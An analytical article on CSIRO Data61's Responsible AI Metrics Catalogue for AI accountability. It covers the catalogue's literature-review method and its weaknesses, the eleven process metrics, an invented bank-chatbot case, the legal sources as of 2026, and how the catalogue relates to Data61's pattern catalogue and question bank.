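# The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue from CSIRO's Data61: measuring accountability for AI

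## What the catalogue is and how it was compiled

The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue is a list of checks for judging whether an organisation can be held accountable for the AI systems it builds, buys or runs. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, November 2023) sets out eleven practices and the laws, tools and documents that go with them. The paper has metrics only for accountability, one of eight voluntary AI ethics principles that the Australian government issued in 2019. The other seven include fairness, privacy and contestability. In *Helping businesses manage responsible AI* (March 2024), CSIRO, the national science agency that employed the researchers, announced a catalogue for all eight principles and said it was still being developed.

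Boming Xia, Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Sung Une Lee, Yue Liu and Zhenchang Xing wrote *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*. All six worked at Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, and most also had a university affiliation. They presented the paper on 14 April 2024 at CAIN, a conference on software engineering for AI, where it was a candidate for a distinguished paper award. CSIRO (2026) reported in May that it was combining Data61 with its manufacturing researchers as "CSIRO Technology" and would gradually retire the Data61 name. According to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing amalgamation* (2026), about 120 people had left Data61 over the previous two years.

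Zhu and Lu define responsible AI, in CSIRO's *Responsible AI explainer*, as developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while limiting the risk of harm. By 2023 many governments and companies had published principles for responsible AI, and these largely agreed with one another. The Data61 team thought them too general to act on. In CSIRO's *Operationalising Responsible AI*, the team argues that principles without concrete tools give practitioners little more than truisms, and that technical work has gone mostly into principles that can be treated mathematically, such as privacy and fairness. Accountability is harder to treat this way because whether anyone can answer for a system depends on job descriptions, contracts, records and complaint channels, most of which lie outside the model. The team therefore looked for practices that an organisation could confirm or deny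 having, mostly with a yes or a no.

### Accountability and the obstacles to it

The catalogue uses "accountability" to mean having to justify one's actions to an overseeing authority that can impose consequences. This is broader than liability, which is legal responsibility for damage and often leads to a payment. For example, a company may have to answer to the public for a decision that no court would punish.

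Xia and colleagues divide accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability. Responsibility concerns who answers to whom for each part of an AI system's life. Auditability concerns what they answer for, and it requires records that let others check what people did and decided. Redressability concerns putting things right after harm. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant because of an error in its training data. The bank has dealt with responsibility if a named team answers for the model and the bank and its supplier have agreed which of them answers for the data. It has dealt with auditability if an investigator could trace the rejection to the faulty data, and with redressability if the applicant can report the mistake and the bank has a procedure for correcting it. Xia and colleagues treat transparency as a condition for all three rather than a fourth facet,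 since nobody can contest a decision without information about it.

The definition includes the authority's power to impose consequences, but none of the three facets is devoted to it. A regulator or a court usually holds that power, whereas the facets mostly describe arrangements that an organisation makes for itself. An organisation could have all three in place even if nobody were able to penalise it.

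Xia and colleagues draw on two sources to explain why accountability is hard to achieve. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, identified four barriers in 1996, and A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two co-authors revisited them for machine learning in a 2022 paper. Xia and colleagues then add what they think changes with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code.

The "many hands" problem is that so many parties help to build and run an AI system, including suppliers of third-party tools, that responsibility is spread among them. Generative AI adds more parties, since one company may train a model, a second may adapt it, and a third may use it through a cloud service without holding a copy. "Bugs" in AI include biased data, modelling errors and flawed designs as well as coding mistakes, and they are hard to predict because machine learning is statistical. The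 authors argue that such faults have wider consequences in a large generative model, and that because the model is probabilistic, it is often impossible to explain a particular output clearly.

The "computer as scapegoat" is the habit of blaming the machine as if it were a moral agent, which draws attention away from the people behind it. This is easier to do with generative models because they seem human-like and their workings are opaque. "Ownership without liability" describes firms that claim rights over an AI system while avoiding responsibility for its effects. The authors see a more severe form of this among owners of proprietary generative models, who take credit for successes, disown failures and disclose too little for outsiders to audit the models.

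These additions are claims about degree, and the catalogue gives no cases to support them. It also does not link each obstacle to a metric. Some links are easy to infer. Assigning roles addresses the problem of many hands, and keeping records of data and models makes faults easier to trace. The metrics are weakest on ownership without liability. They mention liability only as one of several matters that a company selling AI as a service should settle by agreement, and a company can use that agreement to disclaim responsibility for its failures.

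### Process, resource and product metrics

The catalogue's layout comes from a software engineering textbook, Norman Fenton and James Bieman's *Software Metrics*, which sorts measurements by whether they concern processes, resources or products. Xia and colleagues adapted this scheme to AI accountability. In their version, a process metric is a check that an organisation carries out a given practice. A resource metric is a law, standard or tool that supports the practice. A product metric is a document or system feature that results from the practice and can serve as evidence of it. For data provenance, one of the eleven practices, the process metric is whether the organisation records where its data came from and how it processed them. A standard template for describing datasets is a resource, and the completed records are the product.

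The resource metrics are metrics only in a loose sense. An organisation can consult and obey an entry such as the EU AI Act, but the entry gives it no value to report. The term "product metrics" can also mislead. These entries are things like procedure manuals, audit reports, training certificates and automatic logging, and none measures how good or harmful a model's answers are, although the paper's abstract describes product metrics as reflecting the outputs of AI systems.

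To show what was new, the authors compared the catalogue with four other efforts as they stood in 2023: the AI measurement work of NIST, the US standards agency; the OECD's online catalogue of AI metrics; Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose; and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. In the comparison, "model-level" metrics concern properties of a trained model, such as accuracy or bias, while "system-level" metrics extend beyond the model.

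| Work, as the authors classed it in 2023 | Level | Accountability | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Model | No | No |
| OECD | Model | No | Partly |
| Stanford index | System | No | Yes, and nothing else |
| AI Verify | System | Yes | No |
| Metrics catalogue | System | Yes | Yes |

On this reckoning AI Verify already had accountability metrics, and the catalogue's novelty lay in combining them with attention to generative AI.

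At least two of the rows are now out of date. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced draft practices for evaluating language models and AI agents, and it sought comments on them until 31 March 2026. It followed them with a draft method for organisations to design their own assessments of AI systems, including generative ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The Stanford team rewrote its indicators for 2025 to cover company practices as well as technology, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The new list, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), includes a body that reviews a model before release, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of incidents. These bear on accountability, though the index gives credit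 for disclosing information, while the catalogue gives credit for having the practice.

The OECD row is more accurate, as long as it refers only to metrics. The metrics in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* are still technical and are often equations. The catalogue also includes governance frameworks and other procedural aids, but it lists them as tools.

### The literature review

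The authors collected the eleven practices through a multivocal literature review, a systematic review of both academic papers and "grey" literature, which is the reports and frameworks that governments, companies and other bodies publish outside academic journals. They reasoned that academic work alone could lag behind practice and that grey literature alone could lack rigour.

The researchers ran the academic search on 26 September 2023 in IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect, Springer and Google Scholar. A paper qualified if its title contained "accountability" or "accountable" along with one of nine terms for AI, such as "machine learning" or "frontier model". The search had no limit on publication date and returned 221 results. The researchers also went through the proceedings of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing,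 and picked out 33 papers with "accountability" or "accountable" in the title.

The authors then screened abstracts for relevance, read the remaining papers in depth, and kept those that described actual accountability practices. They excluded papers not written in English and conference papers that a journal version had replaced, and they judged quality by criteria such as the clarity of a study's aims and the soundness of its design. Forty studies remained, of which 26 dated from 2021 or 2022 and six from 2023.

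For the grey literature, the team searched Google with the same keywords and got 146 results. It also examined six governance frameworks: the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool, New South Wales's AI Assurance Framework, Microsoft's impact assessment template and AI Verify. Seven grey sources passed the screening, and the team then followed references from one document to the next, which brought the total to 24. It is unclear whether the original seven include the six frameworks, in which case only one of them came from the Google search.

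The authors extracted practices by hand from these 64 sources and sorted them by thematic coding, in which a researcher labels passages of text and groups the labels into themes. They took the three top-level criteria, responsibility, auditability and redressability, from their definition of accountability before they began. They drew the five sub-criteria from the sources: RAI (responsible AI) oversight, RAI competence, systematic oversight, compliance checking and redress-by-design. One author did the coding, three others reviewed it and commented, and the group made changes until they agreed.

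### Weaknesses of the method

The search string for paper titles included "accountability" but no terms for its parts, so it would have missed a paper on auditing machine learning systems, or on how people can appeal against an automated decision, unless the title also used "accountability". This may help explain why the results are uneven, with five process metrics for responsibility, four for auditability and two for redressability. Australia's AI principles treat contestability, the ability to challenge what an AI system does, as separate from accountability, so papers on redress may well use that term instead.

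The search terms for AI were also narrow. They did not include "algorithm" or "algorithmic", which many scholars of accountability prefer. The search would have missed Nissenbaum's 1996 article, the source of the four obstacles, because of its title, "Accountability in a computerized society". The hand search at FAccT avoided this problem for that one conference because it required only the accountability words. Following references could have found more of the missing works, but the paper reports doing so only for the grey literature. The authors acknowledge in general terms that they may have missed relevant works.

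Only eleven of the catalogue's 64 sources are from 2023, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most of the practices therefore come from writing about earlier kinds of AI, and in many places the authors extended them to generative models themselves. That is reasonable for a practice like assigning roles, but it is still their judgement, and the literature they reviewed can offer only limited support for the claim that the catalogue suits generative AI.

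Because only one person coded the material, it is hard to tell whether the categories reflect the texts or that person's judgement. The rate of agreement between two independent coders would give some idea, but the paper reports no such figure. Three reviewers commented on the finished scheme, which is a weaker test because people tend to adjust what is in front of them rather than start again. The paper identifies subjective interpretation as the main threat to the study's internal validity, and some of the category boundaries do look movable. Built-in redundancy, meaning backup components that keep a system running when something fails, is listed under redressability, but its heading is numbered 2.2.4, which would place it under auditability. That may be a typing error or left over from an earlier arrangement. A second coder might reasonably have put redundancy under reliability instead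 of accountability.

The resource and product metrics are less well supported than the process metrics. The authors extracted them only where they had already found a relevant process metric, so the catalogue could not include a useful tool or document with no matching practice. They concede that their sources often mentioned resources and products only implicitly, which makes some entries inferences. Of the five groups of documents that the paper gives as evidence of responsibility, three have no source of their own: the statements of risk tolerance, the training certificates and the capability reports. The authors also clearly misclassify at least one resource, listing the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights under "hard laws" although it is a White House document that never had legal force.

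The number of sources that recommend a practice is also a poor guide to whether it works. The paper's passage on auditing cites nineteen works and its passage on built-in redundancy cites two, one of them a page of advice from OpenAI to its customers. This shows only that auditing is recommended more often. Xia and colleagues chose sources that described a practice clearly, and did not require evidence that the practice had reduced harm or helped anyone obtain redress. The sources are also not independent of one another. Seventeen of the 24 grey documents were found through other documents, and frameworks that cite each other tend to repeat each other's advice. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025) notes that the OECD has gathered more than 1,000 tools for trustworthy AI, also without assessing their effectiveness, and finds little evidence that any of them is in wide use. Xia and colleagues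 accept that their metrics need empirical validation, and in 2023 they described user testing as under way.

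## The eleven process metrics and the evidence they ask for

Xia and colleagues group the eleven process metrics under five sub-criteria, which fall under responsibility, auditability and redressability. The table shows this arrangement and the documents or system features that would count as evidence of each practice. "RAI" stands for responsible AI.

| Facet | Sub-criterion | Process metric | Evidence left behind |
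| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | RAI oversight | Roles and responsibilities | Procedure manuals, contracts, position descriptions, recruitment practices, workforce strategy |
| Responsibility | RAI oversight | RAI governance committee | Policy document on the committee |
| Responsibility | RAI oversight | Organisational AI risk tolerance | Policy document on risk tolerance and mitigation |
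| Responsibility | RAI competence | RAI training | Training certificates |
| Responsibility | RAI competence | RAI capability assessment | Assessment reports |
| Auditability | Systematic oversight | Data provenance | Provenance records, version control |
| Auditability | Systematic oversight | Model provenance | Provenance records, version control |
| Auditability | Systematic oversight | System provenance and logging | Provenance records, logs, automatic logging, version control |
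| Auditability | Compliance checking | Auditing | Audit reports, compliance certificates, licences |
| Redressability | Redress-by-design | Incident reporting and response | Incident and response documents, features for user feedback and reports |
| Redressability | Redress-by-design | Built-in redundancy | Backup components or functions |

Each metric in the paper has a title, a short rationale and a list of "key considerations", which describe what a good version of the practice includes. An organisation that wants to use the catalogue as a checklist has to write its own questions, because the metrics are not worded as questions.

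The metrics depend on one another. If a company has assigned roles, an investigator knows whom to ask about a fault. Records show what those people did, and auditors check whether the records are complete and whether the conduct met the rules. An incident report starts a repair, but to carry it out the company needs someone responsible for the fault and logs that show where it arose. A company with a complaints form but no logs could receive a report and be unable to investigate it.

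### Responsibility

Xia and colleagues want organisations to formally assign roles in five areas. Design and development runs from planning and data collection to testing, and includes fine-tuning (further training a large model for a particular use). Deployment and maintenance covers monitoring, fixing and upgrading a running system. Procurement and integration should involve procurement specialists as well as developers, and requires people who can judge a supplier's system on legal compliance, security and fit with the organisation's values. Governance and compliance covers policy, regulation and audits. The fifth area is offering AI as a service, which requires clear agreements on permitted uses, data governance and liability.

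The catalogue also recommends that organisations deal with overlaps and conflicts between roles. When roles overlap, two teams can each assume that the other is monitoring a model. The considerations identify the work that needs an owner but don't specify whom the owner answers to, which is half of the catalogue's definition of responsibility.

The governance committee partly fills that gap. It oversees AI systems from conception to retirement and helps decide difficult questions of ethics and risk. Xia and colleagues recommend including senior leaders and members from law, ethics, academia and technology, and give Microsoft's Responsible AI Council as a model. They do not require any member to be independent of the organisation, though their mention of academia suggests they had some outsiders in mind.

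Risk tolerance is the amount of AI risk an organisation is willing to accept. The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue recommends sorting systems into tiers like the four in the EU AI Act, which range from unacceptable to minimal risk. It adds that a healthcare system may need a different tolerance from a retail one, and that very rigid data protection can hold back innovation. The Act's tiers are an awkward model for risk tolerance because they determine which legal duties apply to a system. A company that copied them would still have to decide which risks to refuse even when the law allows them.

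Training should cover technical, ethical and legal matters as well as risk management, and it should differ by role and continue as the technology changes. The capability assessment then uses exams, practical exercises and scenarios to check whether staff can apply what they learned, so training is one of the few practices in the catalogue whose effect has its own metric. The assessment also rates the organisation as a whole, for which the authors suggest a maturity model, a scale of how developed an organisation's practices are. The results feed back into training and policy.

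### Auditability

For data provenance, Xia and colleagues want a record, with a version history, of the data's sources and characteristics, how it was collected and processed, and how the organisation used it. They also want organisations to check that the data is accurate, relevant and representative, and that its use is lawful. They consider this especially important for generative models because very large datasets raise copyright and privacy problems.

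Model provenance covers the model's design, decision thresholds, known limitations, and intended and unintended uses. The organisation should also record why it chose the model and how it validated it. An organisation that uses another company's model can rarely provide all of this, since the supplier holds the training data and may not disclose it. The paper does not explain how such an organisation should complete the record, though it lists adapting the catalogue to different stakeholders as future work.

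System provenance and logging extends the records to the complete system, including the ordinary software around the model. As part of this, the organisation should track versions of the architecture and code, and the decisions and trade-offs that shaped the system, in enough detail to show how a choice at one stage affected a later one. For example, if a team accepts a less accurate model because it responds faster, an investigator should be able to use the record to connect that choice to later errors.

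For systems in use, Xia and colleagues want organisations to log all user queries and the system's responses, all errors and failures with the steps taken to resolve them, and all configuration changes as they happen. They also want organisations to identify the AI components in these systems and manage their vulnerabilities, as software companies already do with third-party code. AI components need separate attention because developers may update or retrain them often.

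Logging every query creates a privacy risk that this metric leaves out, because people type personal information into chatbots and a full log stores all of it. The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue mentions data protection law under data provenance, but its considerations for logging don't limit who may read the logs or how long an organisation may keep them. A company could satisfy the metric while weakening its customers' privacy, which is a separate principle in Australia's list.

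The resources for record-keeping include standard templates such as datasheets for data, model cards for models and system cards for whole systems. The catalogue also mentions knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, and blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose entries are hard to alter later but may have been false when recorded.

Auditors use these records. Xia and colleagues recommend both internal and external audits, with safeguards for the auditors' independence, and they distinguish three techniques. A technical audit examines data and code, an empirical audit measures the system's outputs for given inputs, and a governance audit evaluates procedures and decisions. Auditors using different techniques can reach different conclusions about the same system. For example, a governance audit might find that a lender followed every procedure in approving a model, while an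 empirical audit finds that the model rejects qualified applicants.

The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue recommends audits before deployment, regularly after it, and again after an incident. It also recommends results that outsiders can verify, for instance through licences or certificates, and a process for acting on the findings in order of severity, impact and feasibility. It does not specify who should issue the certificates or what standard a system should meet to receive one, so a certificate alone would not show that a system had met any particular standard.

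The supporting resources include a guide to AI audits from the UK's data protection regulator and capAI, a procedure for checking conformity with the EU AI Act. The catalogue also attributes a framework for end-to-end internal auditing to Anne Henriksen and two colleagues. This looks like a citation error, because the description matches the title of a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, which is listed separately in the references.

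### Redressability

The metric on incident reporting and response begins with channels that everyone affected can find and use, such as online forms and hotlines. Xia and colleagues also want a fixed procedure for handling incidents. Staff make an initial assessment, rate the severity, investigate, plan a response and carry out corrective action, tracking progress throughout. Developers then use what they learn to improve the system.

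The Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue separates two kinds of incident record. The log under auditability records errors as they occur, while the incident document under redressability is a later analysis of them, with a timeline, the people responsible, the corrective plan and the outcome. An organisation needs both, because a log can show when a system failed without showing who dealt with the failure or whether the fix worked.

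For built-in redundancy, Xia and colleagues want fallbacks in data storage, computing resources and operating procedures. Their examples are OpenAI's backup infrastructure and Tesla's Autopilot, which has two chips that compare their decisions.

### An invented example: a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank in Ireland has built a chatbot to answer customers' questions, using a language model that another company hosts. The chatbot tells a customer that she can repay her fixed-rate mortgage early without a charge. She repays it, and the bank bills her €1,800. The case and the questions below are invented, but the resources and types of evidence come from the catalogue.

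On roles, the bank could ask whether it has named someone who is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, and whether it has agreed with the supplier which faults each of them must fix. A supporting resource is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, whose playbook suggests documenting, among other things, whether anyone has reviewed a system for compliance with laws and standards. The evidence would be a position description and the contract with the supplier. If the position description names the head of digital services, the bank can still answer yes even if the contract frees the supplier from any responsibility for wrong answers, because the roles are clear.

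EU law would probably not change this. The AI Act treats credit assessment as high-risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but a chatbot that only answers questions about existing products is unlikely to count as high-risk. If it did, the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), would require a written agreement between the bank and its supplier specifying the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. The agreement would not have to settle who pays when the chatbot is wrong.

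For system logging, the bank could be asked whether it can retrieve the conversation and identify the versions of the model, instructions and reference documents in use at the time. A suitable resource is an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's AI components, and the evidence would be the conversation log and the configuration history. If these show that an employee removed the page on early repayment charges two days earlier, the fault lies with the bank. If the configuration had not changed, the cause might be an update to the supplier's model, and the bank would need the supplier's records to find out.

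For incident response, the bank could ask whether a customer can easily report a wrong answer and whether staff have a procedure for investigating and correcting it. The resource is an incident management tool, and the evidence is the completed incident document. When the customer complains, the bank restores the missing page, tests the chatbot and closes the incident. This satisfies all three metrics even though the customer has not recovered the €1,800 loss.

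### The missing check on remedies

Redressability is meant to cover remedy and compensation, but Xia and colleagues describe redress-by-design as detecting, managing and correcting errors within the AI system. That description is about repairing the system rather than the harmed person's situation. Corrective action could include a refund, and an incident document could record one, but neither metric measures whether a harmed person received anything.

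*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* gives redress a broader purpose, which is to let people affected by AI contest decisions, change outcomes and seek compensation or reparation, including through the courts. By that standard, the catalogue covers reporting well but covers little of what should follow a report. Xia and colleagues list laws among the resources for the other two facets but none for redressability, although a harmed person may well need a law to obtain compensation.

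Another metric could fill much of this gap by measuring whether the organisation rules on every claim of harm, gives the claimant its reasons, and pays compensation or reverses the disputed decision when it finds the claim justified. The evidence would be decision letters and payment records, which an auditor could compare with the incident documents.

Redundancy does not fill the gap. The catalogue's main source for it, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, classifies it differently. As summarised in the Insight Centre's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the EU list puts fallback plans under technical robustness and safety, and redress under accountability. There is some case for the catalogue's choice, since it counts alternative procedures as well as spare hardware as redundancy. If bank staff can take over from a failed chatbot, customers have another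 way to get a mistake corrected. Spare servers would have kept the bank's chatbot running but would not have corrected its wrong answer.

### The legal sources in 2026

The catalogue's "hard laws" for responsibility and auditability are the US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the EU AI Act. The Blueprint, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, belongs instead among the "soft laws", the catalogue's term for guidelines and standards. The Blueprint's legal disclaimer states that it is non-binding and that adopting its principles may not satisfy existing statutes, so an organisation that relied on it as hard law could be out of compliance without realising it.

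The Blueprint is now available only as historical material on an archived website. The present administration released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence in March 2026. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it makes recommendations to Congress and doesn't create legal obligations either. It therefore could not replace the Blueprint in the list of hard laws.

The AI Act was still a proposal when Xia and colleagues cited it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the "hard law" label is now correct, but many of its duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed areas such as employment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, this did not affect the bans on certain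 practices or the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied. The transparency duties generally began on 2 August 2026.

The amendments also weakened the legal support for the capability assessment. The Act had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The law therefore still supports the training metric, but the capability assessment goes beyond what the law requires.

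The third legal source, the AI Liability Directive, never became law. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier for people to claim damages for harm from AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have eased the victim's burden of proof by creating a "presumption of causality" that the defendant could rebut. It would also have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Xia and colleagues write that the directive would introduce strict liability (liability without fault) for high-risk systems. The Parliament had called for that in 2020, but its summary of the Commission's proposal does not include it.

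The European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, and the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The directive was the paper's only example of a legal response to "ownership without liability". The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, according to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. This directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. An updated catalogue could list it as a resource for redressability.

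## How the catalogue fits with the question bank and the pattern catalogue

Data61 built two other tools for responsible AI around the same time as the metrics catalogue. The question bank contains questions that an assessor can ask the people behind an AI system to identify its risks. The pattern catalogue contains practices and designs that could reduce those risks. An organisation can then use the metrics to check that it has adopted a practice and document what it did. For example, an assessor might learn from an interview that nobody is sure who is responsible for a model. One of the patterns is to write such responsibilities into formal contracts, and the organisation can use the metric on roles to confirm that the contracts exist.

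The researchers state only part of this arrangement. CSIRO's *Operationalising Responsible AI* describes assessing a project against the ethics principles and then recommending mitigations from the pattern catalogue. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wrote that they were building a question bank and a risk assessment tool that would draw on the patterns. The researchers are less explicit about where the metrics fit. Xia and colleagues cite the question bank only to justify their choice of governance frameworks, and they cite the pattern catalogue on maturity models and redundant components. They do not match each metric with a question or a pattern, so the last step is inferred from what the tools contain.

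Some indirect evidence supports the inference. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) discussed the question bank with the developers of a prototype chatbot for assessing AI risks, and concluded that the bank lacked the concrete risk metrics such a tool would need. The metrics catalogue came out later that year. CSIRO has since used the question bank and the metrics together in a framework for investors.

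### The pattern catalogue

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that often comes up in a particular context. CSIRO compares the pattern catalogue to a deck of instructional cards. Like the metrics catalogue, it came from a multivocal literature review, but its review had over four times as many sources (205 academic and 69 grey). The grey count understates the material covered because Lu and colleagues counted each company once, recording the 13 tools they found on Microsoft's website as a single item.

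The search terms for the pattern catalogue covered all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles, so the search could find papers on contestability or safety that never used the word "accountability". It ended on 31 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. The pattern catalogue therefore draws even less on writing about generative AI than the metrics do.

Lu and colleagues sort the patterns into three groups. Governance patterns apply to a whole industry, an organisation or a team, and include certification schemes and ethics committees. Process patterns are practices for particular stages of software development, such as assessing at the outset whether a problem needs AI. Product patterns are features of the AI system itself, such as the "AI mode switcher", which lets a user or operator turn off the AI component.

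Each full entry describes the context, the problem, the solution, its benefits and drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. The entry on "role-level accountability contracts", for instance, addresses the problem that developers concentrate on technical matters and may not know the ethical principles. The solution is a formal contract that defines who is accountable when the system misbehaves. The benefit is that developers keep ethics in mind at every step, and the drawback is that the contracts may cause employees stress. The known use is an agreement template from Australia's National Data Commissioner for sharing government data, which is a rather loose example because such an agreement need not specify which employee is accountable for an AI system.

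The number of patterns depends on the version. In February 2023, *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave a total of 63 (24 governance, 17 process and 22 product patterns), although it lists only 21 product patterns. The final paper on the pattern catalogue, dated September 2023, describes 55, because it has only 14 product patterns. The seven listed earlier but missing from the final paper all concern fairness, privacy or explainability. They may have moved to the "principle-specific patterns" group in CSIRO's online *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*. CSIRO has also mapped the online patterns to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

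The pattern and metrics catalogues use the words "product" and "process" differently. A product pattern is a feature that developers design into a system, whereas a product metric is evidence that a practice leaves behind. Automatic logging can be both, but a training certificate can only be a product metric because it isn't part of any AI system. Having a governance committee is a process metric, but the pattern catalogue lists such committees under governance and reserves "process" for the stages of development.

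Many of the metrics closely match one of the patterns. Xia and colleagues' citations support the pairings for capability assessment and redundancy in the table below. The other pairings are based on comparing the descriptions of the metrics and patterns.

| Process metric | Closest pattern | Drawback given for the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roles and responsibilities | Role-level accountability contract | May cause stress for employees |
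| RAI governance committee | Ethics committee | May lack the expertise for a particular case |
| RAI training | Ethics training | Covers only some of the skills in the time available |
| RAI capability assessment | RAI maturity model | Results depend on the quality of the model |
| Model provenance | Multi-level co-versioning (tracking versions of data, models and code together) | Adds to development costs |
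| Auditing | Independent oversight | Can fail if the overseers are not independent enough |
| Built-in redundancy | Homogeneous redundancy (several identical components) | None given |

The patterns' drawbacks are useful because the metrics don't list any. A company with a governance committee can answer yes to the metric, but it would learn only from the pattern that the committee might not be competent to review a medical system. Lu and colleagues warn that people can forge the certificates recommended in the auditing metric, and that certification is usually complex, slow and expensive.

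Incident reporting has no close counterpart in the pattern catalogue. None of its 55 patterns is mainly about handling complaints or compensating people. The closest is a "recourse channel" within the AI mode switcher, through which users or operators can report a bad decision. The pattern catalogue therefore shares the metrics' weakness on remedies. Lu and colleagues also found that most responsible AI tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon dealt with matters such as privacy, security and fairness, and they called for more work on accountability and contestability, among other principles.

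### The question bank

The question bank grew out of C2AIRA (2023), a mapping study (a survey that classifies existing work) in which Boming Xia and colleagues compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk. Lee and colleagues concluded from it that the field lacked a comprehensive set of questions with several levels of detail and links to other standards. They then chose five well-known frameworks that contained risk questions and came from different regions and from industry. Four were the government frameworks from the EU, the US, Canada and New South Wales that Xia and colleagues later reused for the metrics. The fifth was Microsoft's impact assessment guide, and the metrics draw on its accompanying template. A question and a metric may agree because both came from the same document, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

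The five frameworks yielded 382 questions, which Lee and colleagues condensed to 293 in 31 categories. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes the next version, which has 245 questions in 26 categories. Although the total fell, the number of accountability questions rose from 36 to 57. Of the 57, 22 come from ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, and without them the number would have fallen by one. The growth therefore mostly reflects the standard's requirements rather than the team finding more ways for accountability to fail. The metrics catalogue came out a month before the final standard, so none of its metrics are based on the standard.

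The question bank has first-level questions for executives, second-level questions for senior managers and third-level questions for practitioners. On explainability, an assessor might ask an executive whether all users can understand the system's results, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer whether the team looked for the simplest suitable model.

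To save time, the assessor selects the relevant principles and starts each category with its top-level question. The assessor can then go through the rest of the category or move on to the next one. However, an executive who is wrongly confident about a system may give a reassuring answer, leading the assessor to skip the detailed questions that would have exposed the problem.

The question bank divides accountability into five categories, which in the 2023 version include auditability, redress and trade-offs. The metrics catalogue has three facets, two of which match auditability and redress. Trade-offs have no facet of their own, and Xia and colleagues treat them mainly as something to record in a system's history. The question bank also has questions about how an organisation identifies the interests and values at stake and decides between them. A company could record every trade-off it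 made and still have no good answer to these questions.

The questions on redress also go further than the metrics. They cover whether an organisation has ways to provide redress when harm occurs, and whether it tells users and third parties about them. In the invented example of the bank's chatbot, these questions would have drawn attention to the customer's €1,800 loss. But a bank could truthfully say that it had a redress procedure even if it had never paid anyone.

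The question bank treats contestability as a principle separate from accountability and has only four questions on it in each version, compared with 71 on human wellbeing in 2023. The metrics catalogue has no metric for whether people can challenge a decision, so an organisation could work through all the accountability questions and all the metrics and still overlook contestability.

### The test on eight research projects

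Lee and colleagues tried out the question bank in 2023 on eight projects at a national research organisation. Most were scientific projects with an AI component, including one on drug discovery, and all were at an early stage. In each session, a risk assessor interviewed one to four people for about an hour and a half, with one or two observers present. There were two rounds of interviews, the first in January and February. The team rated the risks on a three-by-three matrix, which normally combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

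Of the eight principles, accountability had the highest combined level of medium and high risk, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible for what and their work was hard to trace. The metrics on roles and provenance address these problems, which is some evidence that the catalogue targets real weaknesses.

However, undocumented responsibilities are unsurprising in early research projects. A bank already using a lending model might have thorough records and quite different problems. The first interviews also found low contestability risk in most projects, but this is hard to interpret. A drug discovery tool may make few decisions that anyone would want to contest, or four questions may have been too few to uncover a risk. The ratings also involved judgement, and Lee and colleagues planned to develop less subjective scoring methods.

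Participants found the questions useful for identifying risks but thought there were too many. An assessor who asked all 293 in 90 minutes would have about 18 seconds for each question and its answer. Some questions were also irrelevant to a project's current stage, and participants suggested sorting them by stage of development. The cut to 245 questions would raise the time for each to only 22 seconds, so assessors still have to be selective. The problem could grow if organisations add more specialised tools. CSIRO's *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026) is a sample from a separate bank with 253 questions on inclusiveness alone.

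### Logging, from question to metric

All three tools deal with logging a system's decisions. In the 2024 version of the question bank, Lee and colleagues link three questions about logging directly to a pattern in the pattern catalogue called the black box.

The main logging question in the 2023 version, which comes from the EU's assessment list, is whether an organisation has made its system auditable, for instance by logging the system's processes and outcomes. A related question from the Canadian framework is whether the audit trail identifies the authority named in legislation, which makes more sense for a government agency than for a company. The question bank also has a traceability question under transparency, so an assessor who covers both principles will ask for much the same information twice.

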